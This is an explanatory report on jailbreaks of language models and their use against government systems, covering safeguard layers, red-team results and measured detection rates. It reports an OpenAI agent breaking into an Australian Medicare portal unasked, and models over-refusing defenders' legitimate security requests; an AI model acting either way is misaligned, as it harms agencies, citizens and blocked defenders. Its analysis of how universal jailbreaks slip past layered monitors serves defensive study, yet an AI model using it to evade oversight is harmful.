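# Jailbreaking language models for help with cyberattacks on governments

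## What a jailbreak is and where it enters an attack on a government

Large language models are programs that produce text, including working code, in response to written instructions called prompts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them and forbid customers from using them to break into other people's computers. They enforce this ban with safeguards, meaning all measures that limit misuse, from how they train a model to closing accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should withhold. Some attackers have used that help to attack governments, and investigators later recovered records left by one such attack, on Mexican government agencies.

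Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's models, adds a minor kind, in which the user gets only an answer that was probably harmless and that the company had blocked as a precaution.

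People measure whether a jailbreak is "universal" against different lists of requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses the word for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model, and the institute's main worked example concerns biological misuse. Anthropic, writing about hacking, uses it for a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A jailbreak that is universal on one list is therefore not necessarily universal on the other.

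### Why safeguards can fail to a prompt

When a company hires someone to test its defences, the two sign a contract, and the tester can check who is asking. A model has little to go on beyond the text it receives, and anyone can type anything. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) conclude that a request alone does not, in general, reveal what its author intends. In their example, two requests called for identical actions and differed only in an opening passage, yet three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

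Purpose matters so much here because security work is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. A programmer who asks a model to look for vulnerabilities (flaws in software that weaken its security) may want to repair them, while an attacker would use the same list to break in. Professional testers also do work that sounds criminal, such as breaking into systems, widening their own permissions and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), but they have the owner's consent. The difference, according to Anthropic, is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and the code contains neither fact.

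Models that cannot determine a user's purpose tend to rely on signs of it, which can make defenders look like attackers and attackers look like defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in which every participant was defending a system. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words also used to describe attacks, but 11.2% of requests with the same meaning and without those words. The results come from one competition, and refusal rates varied widely across the three models, from 6.6% to 19.5%. Still, every refused request came from a defender, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were detecting intent.

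Blocking everything that looks like hacking would mostly hurt defenders. Linder and colleagues write that the benefit to defence is spread across a great many ordinary users, while the risk is often concentrated among a smaller number of highly capable attackers, and a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. They propose that developers judge a request by its technical content and ignore the stated purpose. A developer would consider how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do and how much expertise the answer replaces. It would then weigh these risks against the benefit to a defender and how often legitimate users make similar requests.

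This is a sensible way to write a policy, and it would stop two identical requests from having different outcomes. But as Linder and colleagues acknowledge, it does not cover attacks split across several requests that each contribute almost nothing but together contribute a great deal. A person or another system has to review those requests together. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it places several layers of safeguards around its models.

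### The stages of an intrusion

An attack on a network is a series of tasks, and a model could help with each of them. Attackers first look for targets by learning which computers an organisation exposes to the internet, what software those computers run and who works there. They then get in through a vulnerability or with a stolen or guessed password. From the first machine they move through the network, gaining wider permissions until they reach the systems they want. Finally they take data out or cause damage, for instance by encrypting an agency's files and demanding a ransom.

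At the first stage, a model can read and sort public material far faster than a person, including material in languages the attacker does not know. To help the attacker get in, it can explain a published vulnerability or write code. Once the attacker is inside, it can interpret an unfamiliar system and suggest what deserves attention. At the end, it can sort through stolen records or help write destructive software. Some of this is already happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international expert review, draws on AI companies' accounts of state-linked and criminal groups that use models to translate technical sources, analyse disclosed vulnerabilities, develop ways to avoid detection and write code for hacking tools.

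The stages also differ in how suspicious they look. Anthropic classifies identifying systems and people from public sources as low-risk dual use, since defenders do it constantly. It classifies breaking into a network and moving through it as high-risk dual use, and it completely prohibits removing stolen data or sabotaging power or water supplies. An attacker therefore faces the least resistance at the start, when the work most resembles ordinary research.

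The breadth of a jailbreak matters because an attack has several stages. A narrow jailbreak may help with only one stage, while a universal one could help with all of them. The network's defenders also have some advantage, because an attacker may need only one flaw to get in but usually has to take several more actions afterward, each of which gives the defenders another chance to notice.

Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A model can help an attacker without providing uplift, for example by finding a vulnerability that free scanning software also finds, even if its safeguards should have blocked the request. Uplift also shrinks as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model jailbroken into finding it just before then would have given an attacker something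 new and dangerous, but the same answer today would provide no uplift because every scanner detects the flaw. Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill, since an answer that saves an expert ten minutes may let a beginner take a step that would otherwise have been impossible for them.

### From chatbot to agent

The first widely used chatbots answered questions, so a person who obtained forbidden advice from one still had to understand it, carry it out on a real system, see what went wrong and ask another question. The need for this work protected governments, because many people who might want to attack one could not have done it.

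An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands. Developers build software around the model that passes its instructions to a computer and returns the results, and the model uses them to choose its next step. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models in early 2023 could complete, without human direction, security tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour. Models have improved considerably since then, and in June 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released that model only to a small group of trusted partners. It offered the public Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so the safeguards are what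 keep most people from using those abilities.

Jailbreaking an agent is more dangerous than jailbreaking a chatbot because the agent may complete a long series of tasks at machine speed, rather than just answer a question, and its operator needs less skill. People also have fewer chances to intervene before something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about agents that fail by accident, and it applies equally to agents that an attacker directs. However, an agent that works through a company's service sends the company a long record of its actions. If someone monitors that record, several hundred commands against an agency's network are much less ambiguous than a single question about a vulnerability.

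### Governments as targets

Governments hold information about nearly everyone, including tax returns, addresses, medical claims, criminal records and identity documents. Citizens mostly cannot refuse to supply it or switch to another provider. If it is stolen, they cannot change a date of birth as they would a password. Criminals can use the information for fraud. A foreign intelligence service may value it more, since it shows who works where, who is ill and who owes money.

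Much of this information sits on old systems. An agency may run benefits or tax software for decades because replacing it is expensive and a failed replacement would stop payments to people who depend on them. Suppliers eventually stop fixing old software, and the staff who understood it retire. A model that can read and explain unfamiliar code is therefore useful to both the agency and an intruder.

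Public services also depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as power or water supply. Operators cannot easily shut these computers down to update them, and restoring a backup does not undo a flood or a hospital's day without electricity. Private companies own a good part of this infrastructure in many countries, but the government usually has to answer for its failure. Attacks that reach operational technology are rare and difficult, but they account for much of the concern about jailbreaks because they could do far more harm than the theft of a database.

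### Prompt injection and agents that act unasked

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though discussions of AI and hacking often conflate the two. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a database, and the model follows them against the wishes of the person using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such attacks particularly hard to defend against because the hostile text comes from outside sources that neither the user nor the developer controls. The person who jailbreaks a model is its user and wants the forbidden result, whereas the user is one of the victims of a prompt injection. A government department that deploys its own agents therefore has to worry about prompt injection even if no one jailbreaks a model.

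Some agents also break into systems without being asked. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal, lacked the safeguards usual in public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body, then turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

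In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and admits that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that those affected included two state bodies, one for crime statistics and one for health. They say the Medicare portal contained private information, whereas Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, calls its contents non-sensitive. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

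Nobody jailbroke this agent. No user was trying to get past a refusal, and the people who set its task wanted figures on spending. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and increased its monitoring. These changes may well prevent a repetition, but they don't stop a customer from talking a public model into helping with an attack. Responsibility is also easier to assign here than in a jailbreak, which involves an attacker as well as the company that made the model. Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University told Hall (2026), in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, that responsibility should rest solely with the company that made the agent.

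The Medicare case bears on jailbreaking because it shows that a model without the usual safeguards could get into a live government system with no human guidance, although a statistics portal is presumably easier to enter than a tax database. It also shows how long a warning can take to reach the government, and an attacker with a jailbroken model would not send one. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but wrote to the responsible agency only on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and according to Information Age, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

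### The kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence about how well safeguards work and what happens when they fail. Developers measure how many harmful requests their own safeguards stop, but these measurements cover only the attacks they thought to include. Red-teaming, in which experts make authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards, can show whether a skilled and patient person gets through and how long it takes. Covert tests, such as those the US government's audit office has run on four chatbots, can show how a product behaves when its maker does not know that anyone is testing it.

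The records from the Mexican breach show what a real attacker asked for and received, which no test can show, but they cover only one case. AI companies' threat reports cover many more attackers and can show what those people use models for, but they include only misuse that the companies found on their own services. Capability tests have models work on practice networks, or compare people who have a model with people who do not. These tests are the best way to estimate uplift, because a jailbreak can succeed completely and still give an attacker nothing new.

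## The safeguards and what their makers measure

Most of what outsiders know about safeguards comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable, and describes the protections against hacking in some detail. It summarizes an internal report, and OpenAI withheld the parts that could help an attacker.

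OpenAI designed these protections to guard against three disasters: a break-in to operational technology, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and an intrusion into international banking that costs billions of dollars. It also wanted to stop small groups of moderate skill from attacking poorly defended systems in bulk. Such attacks are probably the most pressing danger for an ordinary government agency with old software. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could find vulnerabilities and write pieces of exploits, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

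Each of these attacks takes many steps, so OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards, any of which may interrupt an attack before it is finished. OpenAI therefore does not depend on stopping every harmful answer.

### The layers a request meets

The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's policy lets GPT-5.6 teach security, fix faulty code and help a person look for vulnerabilities. It forbids help with malicious software and with some legitimate professional work, such as long automated searches for vulnerabilities.

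Refusal training works best against open requests for forbidden help and less well against requests that resemble permitted work, because the model learned from examples which requests to refuse. When OpenAI switched off the other safeguards and tested the models against attackers who adapted over a long conversation, Sol resisted about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened the systems around the model for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

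The next layer examines the model's internal activity. While a model writes an answer, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, that determine the words it produces. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to appear when the model is about to produce harmful content. OpenAI trained safety classifiers, separate automated systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers, to recognise these patterns. When a classifier finds a match, the system stops sending text to the user while another check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

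Because these classifiers respond to what the model is about to produce, they may catch an answer that turns harmful after an innocent-looking request. But activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers for each one. It added them to Sol and the mid-priced Terra but not to Luna, the cheapest of the three. It also reserves the pausing system for higher-risk uses, and a harmful answer still gets through if the second check wrongly clears it.

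A fast topic filter scans every conversation. It checks only whether the subject is cybersecurity or dangerous biology or chemistry, the two areas that worry OpenAI most, not whether the conversation is harmful. This lets the company avoid running a slower, more expensive check on every conversation. But if the filter misses a conversation about security, the slower check may never run on it. OpenAI reduces that risk on Sol and Terra by running more than one kind of topic classifier and passing a conversation on if any of them flags it.

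The slower check is a reasoning monitor, a second language model that OpenAI trained to sort answers into detailed threat categories and block the high-risk ones. It can consider context that a topic filter ignores, such as whether a student wants an explanation of a famous old attack or a working copy of it. However, it is no better than the first model at finding out who is asking, and it can miss an attack whose parts each look acceptable.

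Account review is meant to catch that kind of attack. Automated systems look for patterns across a user's conversations, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits, and pass some accounts to human reviewers. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access (a scheme for verified security professionals) or close the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each customer so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

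Account enforcement is slow by design, since a pattern takes time to form, and an attacker may already have got something useful by then. OpenAI calls it "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". It also works less well against people who split up their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists, among the threats the company plans for, harmful projects assembled from individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and products.

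With Astra, OpenAI also connected account review to the earlier layers. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would accept from anyone else, and the monitors take in more of that user's history. This is sensible because past behaviour is one of the few clues to a user's purpose that don't come from the request itself, but it does little about someone with a new account.

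### Anthropic's four categories and the safety margin

Anthropic uses a similar mixture of safety training, classifiers, limits on access and later review of conversations. One difference is that when the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block a request, the system falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, even though the underlying model scores far higher at tasks such as writing exploits. A user who triggers the classifiers with a harmless request still gets an answer, though a worse one.

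To decide what the classifiers should block, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | General example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Encrypting an organisation's files to extort money | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its defences | Block it for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a vulnerability that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
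| Benign use | Repairing a vulnerability that someone has already identified | Allow it |

The categories reflect how much a request would help attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly do some of the things on its prohibited list, but it blocks these activities anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great damage. It describes the block on high-risk dual use as temporary, until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

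Anthropic divides searches for vulnerabilities into two categories by difficulty. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, so that someone can repair them. It treats a request as high-risk if only the best human experts could normally find the flaw. Like uplift, this boundary should move as competing models improve. A classifier probably can't apply the rule precisely, though, because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it.

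No classifier separates the categories perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones pass. This safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. A programmer's request for a routine code check might fall within it because the request resembles the start of an attack. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. At launch, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

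A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. It helps only with harmful requests close to the boundary, since a request that looks entirely benign will pass however wide the margin is. A more accurate classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, and this may have happened with a later model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at hacking, yet its safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. They were still more likely to trigger than those of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.

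In August 2026, Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the less capable model after a biology question. Much of the earlier blocking had therefore been avoidable, which suggests that a safeguard's first setting can be much stricter than necessary. Cybersecurity safeguards may not allow as large a reduction, because so much security work is dual use.

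### What the developers measured

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring system on a collection of risky conversations and measured recall, the share that the system flagged. For cybersecurity, recall was 80.6% overall, 74.9% for users' prompts and 79.8% for the model's answers, compared with 94.8% for biology. OpenAI does not explain the gap, but a plausible reason is that the same cybersecurity information can be used for both attack and defense.

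The company deliberately made the test difficult. It took borderline and plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic, added cases that its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and wrote artificial examples of behaviour it had not yet seen. Security experts checked the examples. Because of this selection, the 19.4% miss rate on the test may differ from the miss rate on malicious requests that people actually send.

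The real detection rate could be higher or lower than the rate in the test. Many malicious requests are probably cruder than the ones tested, and the system may catch nearly all of them. But some of the test cases came from OpenAI's own investigations, so they represent attackers the company had found. Someone who studies the safeguards and adapts to them may evade them more often than anyone represented in the test. OpenAI cannot measure the real rate directly, because it would have to count the malicious requests that nobody noticed.

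For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a different measurement, of how often the model itself refuses a jailbreak. It had other AI models write prompts intended to defeat earlier GPT models, then gave the same prompts to each model with the production safeguards switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0%, and GPT-5.5 57.0%.

Chance does not explain this large improvement. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts, run from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol. However, the comparison favours Astra because the prompts were built to defeat its predecessors. OpenAI also used similar attacks in training, which could have taught Astra to recognise one style of attack and little else. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model whose output it had kept out of the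 training data.

These numbers do not measure how often safeguards fail in ordinary use. In the biology version of the test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk prompts, but the attackers had targeted the weaknesses of models like Sol, and the test left out the monitors that would normally examine its answers.

A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too readily. The small model GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. Because a model that refused everything would score 100%, a refusal rate means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

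The eleven-point difference between Astra's 91.5% and the 80.6% for GPT-5.6 does not show that the safeguards improved, because the first figure describes a model without its monitors and the second describes the monitors. OpenAI also used different test material and counted different things in each test, so only comparisons within each test are informative.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5 depend just as heavily on the test. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the company found that the safeguards blocked 100% of offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade them. When it gave automated attackers 400 turns and let them go back whenever they were blocked, they succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic called most of the tasks simple and unrepresentative of real use, and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its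 production system on more complex and realistic ones.

The perfect score and the 5.4% are results for the same product, and a company could have published only the perfect score without saying anything false. The main weakness of developers' measurements is that the developer chooses the requests, the attackers and the definition of success, then publishes the results alongside a product it wants people to trust. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for publishing unflattering numbers, but outsiders can't repeat most of these tests or learn which ones the companies left out.

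OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. "Potentially harmful" activity can include harmless requests that came close to the boundary, so the figure does not show how much of the increase came from attackers. OpenAI describes its approach as deliberately conservative and expects to loosen the safeguards as it learns from real use, which suggests that harmless users account for a fair part of the increase.

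Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of the models it released in November 2026, in which the company said it had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and responded by adjusting where both models refuse high-risk requests. A detection or refusal rate therefore applies only to the model version tested, and a government that relies on an older figure may be relying on safeguards that have since changed.

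### The cost of false alarms

When almost all requests are harmless, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can block many more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor catches 80.6% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would catch about 81 malicious requests and miss 19, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in 125 would be malicious.

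The 100 malicious requests and the 1% false-alarm rate are illustrative assumptions. OpenAI's table of detection rates for GPT-5.6 doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and the number of malicious requests is unknown. But the pattern holds whenever malicious requests are rare. If the monitor in the example caught every attacker, it would stop 19 more malicious requests and still block 10,000 harmless ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would let about 9,000 of those harmless requests through.

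This is also why companies don't close an account after a single block. If they did, more than 99% of the people banned in the example would be innocent. Waiting for a pattern helps because most innocent users trigger an alarm only occasionally. It helps least with security professionals, who may set off as many alarms as a criminal.

Agents make the problem worse because they take many steps. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping each step and the mistakes are independent, an agent has a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once during a harmless 100-step task. This is again only an illustration, but OpenAI has warned customers that it expects Astra's safeguards to sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

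The companies also deliberately withhold some help from defenders. A security team that finds a vulnerability often writes a small exploit to prove that the flaw is real and needs urgent repair. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits under its standard safeguards, compared with 92% for users with one form of trusted access. An agency without this access must write the exploits by hand or use a different tool, while an attacker with a working jailbreak would not face the same limit.

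OpenAI softens the effect by letting users of GPT-5.6 retry a blocked request on a less capable model, much as Anthropic falls back to Opus 4.8. This works well for someone who triggered the classifier by accident while seeking ordinary help, but less well for a defender whose problem may be too hard for the weaker model.

### Why a universal jailbreak gets past several checks

Layers and repeated checks are valuable because an attacker has to pass all of them. Suppose an attack needs five harmful answers and the monitor has an 80.6% chance of catching each one. The attacker then has a 19.4% chance of getting through any one check. If the checks are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next, the chance of getting through all five is 0.194⁵, or about 3 in 10,000.

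A universal jailbreak removes that independence. Suppose 19.4% of attackers have a disguise that always gets any request past the monitor, and the other attackers' disguises always fail. The monitor would still catch 80.6% of harmful requests on average, but anyone who passed the first check would also pass the next four. The chance of passing all five would therefore be 19.4%, about 700 times higher than if the checks were independent. Attackers can also reuse such a disguise or share it.

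OpenAI reasons similarly. It expects an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model to gain anything important. Finding a new jailbreak for each exchange would take much more effort and make the model's answers worse, so for GPT-5.6 the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks and worried less about narrow ones. For the more capable Astra, it also tracks narrow jailbreaks that unlock an important step in a severe attack.

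OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much real checks overlap. The monitor caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the answer. If those two checks had been independent, together they would have caught about 95%. The overall figure was 80.6%, barely better than checking the answers alone. This assumes that OpenAI counted a case as caught when either check flagged it, which seems likely from the figures. Cases that are hard to recognise from the prompt seem mostly hard to recognise from the answer too.

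Developers can try to make the layers fail in different ways. For this reason, OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. The activation classifiers should also help, because a disguise that works on a text reader may not change the model's internal activity in the same way. OpenAI attacked its own system to try to answer part of the question of how much they help.

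For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. It then tested the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a set of security tasks that require an agent to take many steps. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

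When OpenAI switched the blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate dropped to 10.0%. The outer layers stopped most of what refusal training had let through, which is good evidence that they add protection beyond the model's own refusals. But 10% of the tasks is still a lot for a single jailbreak, especially if the attacker can choose among many targets. OpenAI made further changes before the launch, after which this jailbreak succeeded on none of the tasks.

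The zero applies only to that one jailbreak. Outside testers found other universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI searched again before releasing Astra and found new ones that produced help with writing exploits. It made changes to block those too and has kept searching since the release. OpenAI expects that any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

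## Expert attempts to break the safeguards

Developers invite outside experts to attack a model's safeguards before release, which gives some idea of how much time and effort a universal jailbreak takes. OpenAI gives model access to several private red-teaming organisations and to the UK AI Security Institute, which works with developers voluntarily. Anthropic does the same and also pays members of the public who find jailbreaks. Both companies also run their own automated attacks.

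These exercises vary a lot in length. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before its release, while one firm spent about 20 hours testing safeguards similar to those of Claude Fable 5.

Testers usually get more information than customers do. A customer sees only that the system blocked a request. GPT-5.6's testers could also see, in real time, how the classifiers had labelled each request, and could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer. OpenAI also gave the UK institute the exact wording of its policies. According to OpenAI, this access let testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than they could have through the ordinary product.

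Testers and developers also have to agree on what counts as success. In the private testing of GPT-5.6, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced forbidden output on several different examples, which OpenAI graded against written criteria. After this first screen, OpenAI tried the candidates on longer tests, because a jailbreak that gets answers to a few questions may still fail when an agent has to take hundreds of actions. These tests included CyberGym and ExploitBench, which grades how far a model gets towards a working exploit.

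The model must also be able to do the forbidden tasks, or its lack of skill will look like effective safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the company chose tasks its older models could usually complete, so that if a tester failed, the safeguards were the likely reason.

### The tests of GPT-5.6

The UK institute reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the safeguards, and the institute then tried again. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some kept working through long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

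The most worrying part of this result is that the institute succeeded again after OpenAI had seen its earlier attacks and responded to them, which makes luck or a single careless gap a less likely explanation. OpenAI does not say how long each round took, so it is unclear whether the repairs were making the attacks harder.

The institute's access to internal signals probably made it faster. Someone without that access has to guess which layer blocked a request and why, and each failed guess adds to a record that may get the account closed. But real attackers don't have to finish before a launch date, and they can share what they find. OpenAI doesn't compare testers with and without this access, so what took the institute a few hours could take a criminal group days or months.

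The four private organisations tested for more than a month, using both human experts and automated methods. Most knew OpenAI's safeguards well from earlier launches. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before releasing the model, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how many were universal. Their work presumably improved the safeguards, but it gives outsiders little idea of how strong the final safeguards were.

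OpenAI got the most precise numbers when it tested the best jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym. In these tasks, a model receives a description of a known vulnerability in open-source software and has to reproduce it. OpenAI counted a success only when the model solved the task over hundreds of actions without any safeguard stopping it.

A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals is less useful to an attacker if it also makes the model worse at its work. With blocking switched off, this one lowered the success rate on CyberGym by only 0.6 percentage points, which would be about nine tasks on the full set of 1,507.

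The drop to 10.0% with blocking switched on means the safeguards stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbroken model could otherwise have completed. A monitor could achieve this without being good at recognising the jailbreak. If a task takes 200 actions and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of detecting a problem at each one, it would interrupt about 87% of tasks. Alternatively, the monitor might detect most kinds of task every time and always miss the others, in which case an attacker who wanted one of the missed kinds would nearly always succeed. The overall rate is consistent with both explanations, which would require different fixes.

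The later score of zero shows that OpenAI's repair worked against this jailbreak, but the company already knew the jailbreak when it designed the repair, and the next attacker will use a different one. A harder test would use jailbreaks that the people making the repairs had never seen. OpenAI did something similar when it kept one attacking model's output out of Astra's training.

### Whether long tasks protect a model

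OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes many exchanges with a model. It argues that the effort required of an attacker would rise exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak.

Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the length of a task depends on what happens after a block. Suppose a task takes 50 exchanges and an improvised jailbreak works 80% of the time on each one. If a single block ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, and doubling the length of the task makes it about 1 in 5 billion. But if the attacker can retry only the exchange that failed, the task takes 50 ÷ 0.8 attempts on average, or about 63, and doubling its length doubles the number of attempts.

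OpenAI's argument therefore depends on blocks having lasting consequences for the attacker. Account review can impose them, because repeated blocks are one of the patterns it can act on. If a system blocked requests without reviewing the account's history, the length of an attack would provide much less protection. An attacker may also have to spend time changing the approach for each new exchange, which this calculation leaves out.

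The institute's results for GPT-5.6 support OpenAI's choice of priority. The jailbreaks that worked throughout long tasks were universal, and they left the model's abilities largely intact. However, the results are evidence against the hope that such jailbreaks would take considerable time and effort to find. Once someone has one, needing many exchanges to carry out an attack is much less of an obstacle, because the same method keeps working.

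### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5's safeguards were harder to break on long tasks than on single questions, at least at first. Anthropic gave the institute the final launch version of the safeguards and published its interim findings in the institute's own words. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps as an agent. They could not reliably get it to finish long tasks, but they were still testing when Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

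Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They failed sooner for single answers but lasted that long for complete attacks, although the institute had little time and was still adapting its methods to long agentic tasks. It was also working on changes that might have made its attack succeed.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. A method that gets answers to many questions but cannot complete the tasks does not meet that definition, which helps explain how Anthropic could write on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon researchers had already reported a bypass by then, which Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic also said that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, agreed that the safeguards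 were "extraordinarily strong". It gave no figures from their tests, so the remark is weaker evidence than the institute's more detailed and less flattering account.

Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. But the institute's testers developed their own jailbreak and got answers to single requests within hours. The two groups may have asked different questions, but we would expect this difference if developers can block known attacks much more easily than unknown ones.

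Anthropic also paid for jailbreaks through a competition run with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The public part drew about 100,000 attempts and, by Anthropic's estimate, around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts produced narrow ones, both on simpler tasks that defenders might also perform. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak.

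These results are encouraging, but the numbers of attempts make them look stronger than they are. If the 2,000 private submissions had been independent and of similar quality, zero successes would put the success rate of such attempts below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. But the average attempt in the public competition took about 36 seconds, and a patient expert with one good idea may be more likely to succeed than thousands of quick attempts.

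The rules also made the contestants' work harder. They couldn't connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public competition used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, with similar safeguards. One part of those safeguards reads the model's internal activity, so results on one model may not carry over exactly to the other.

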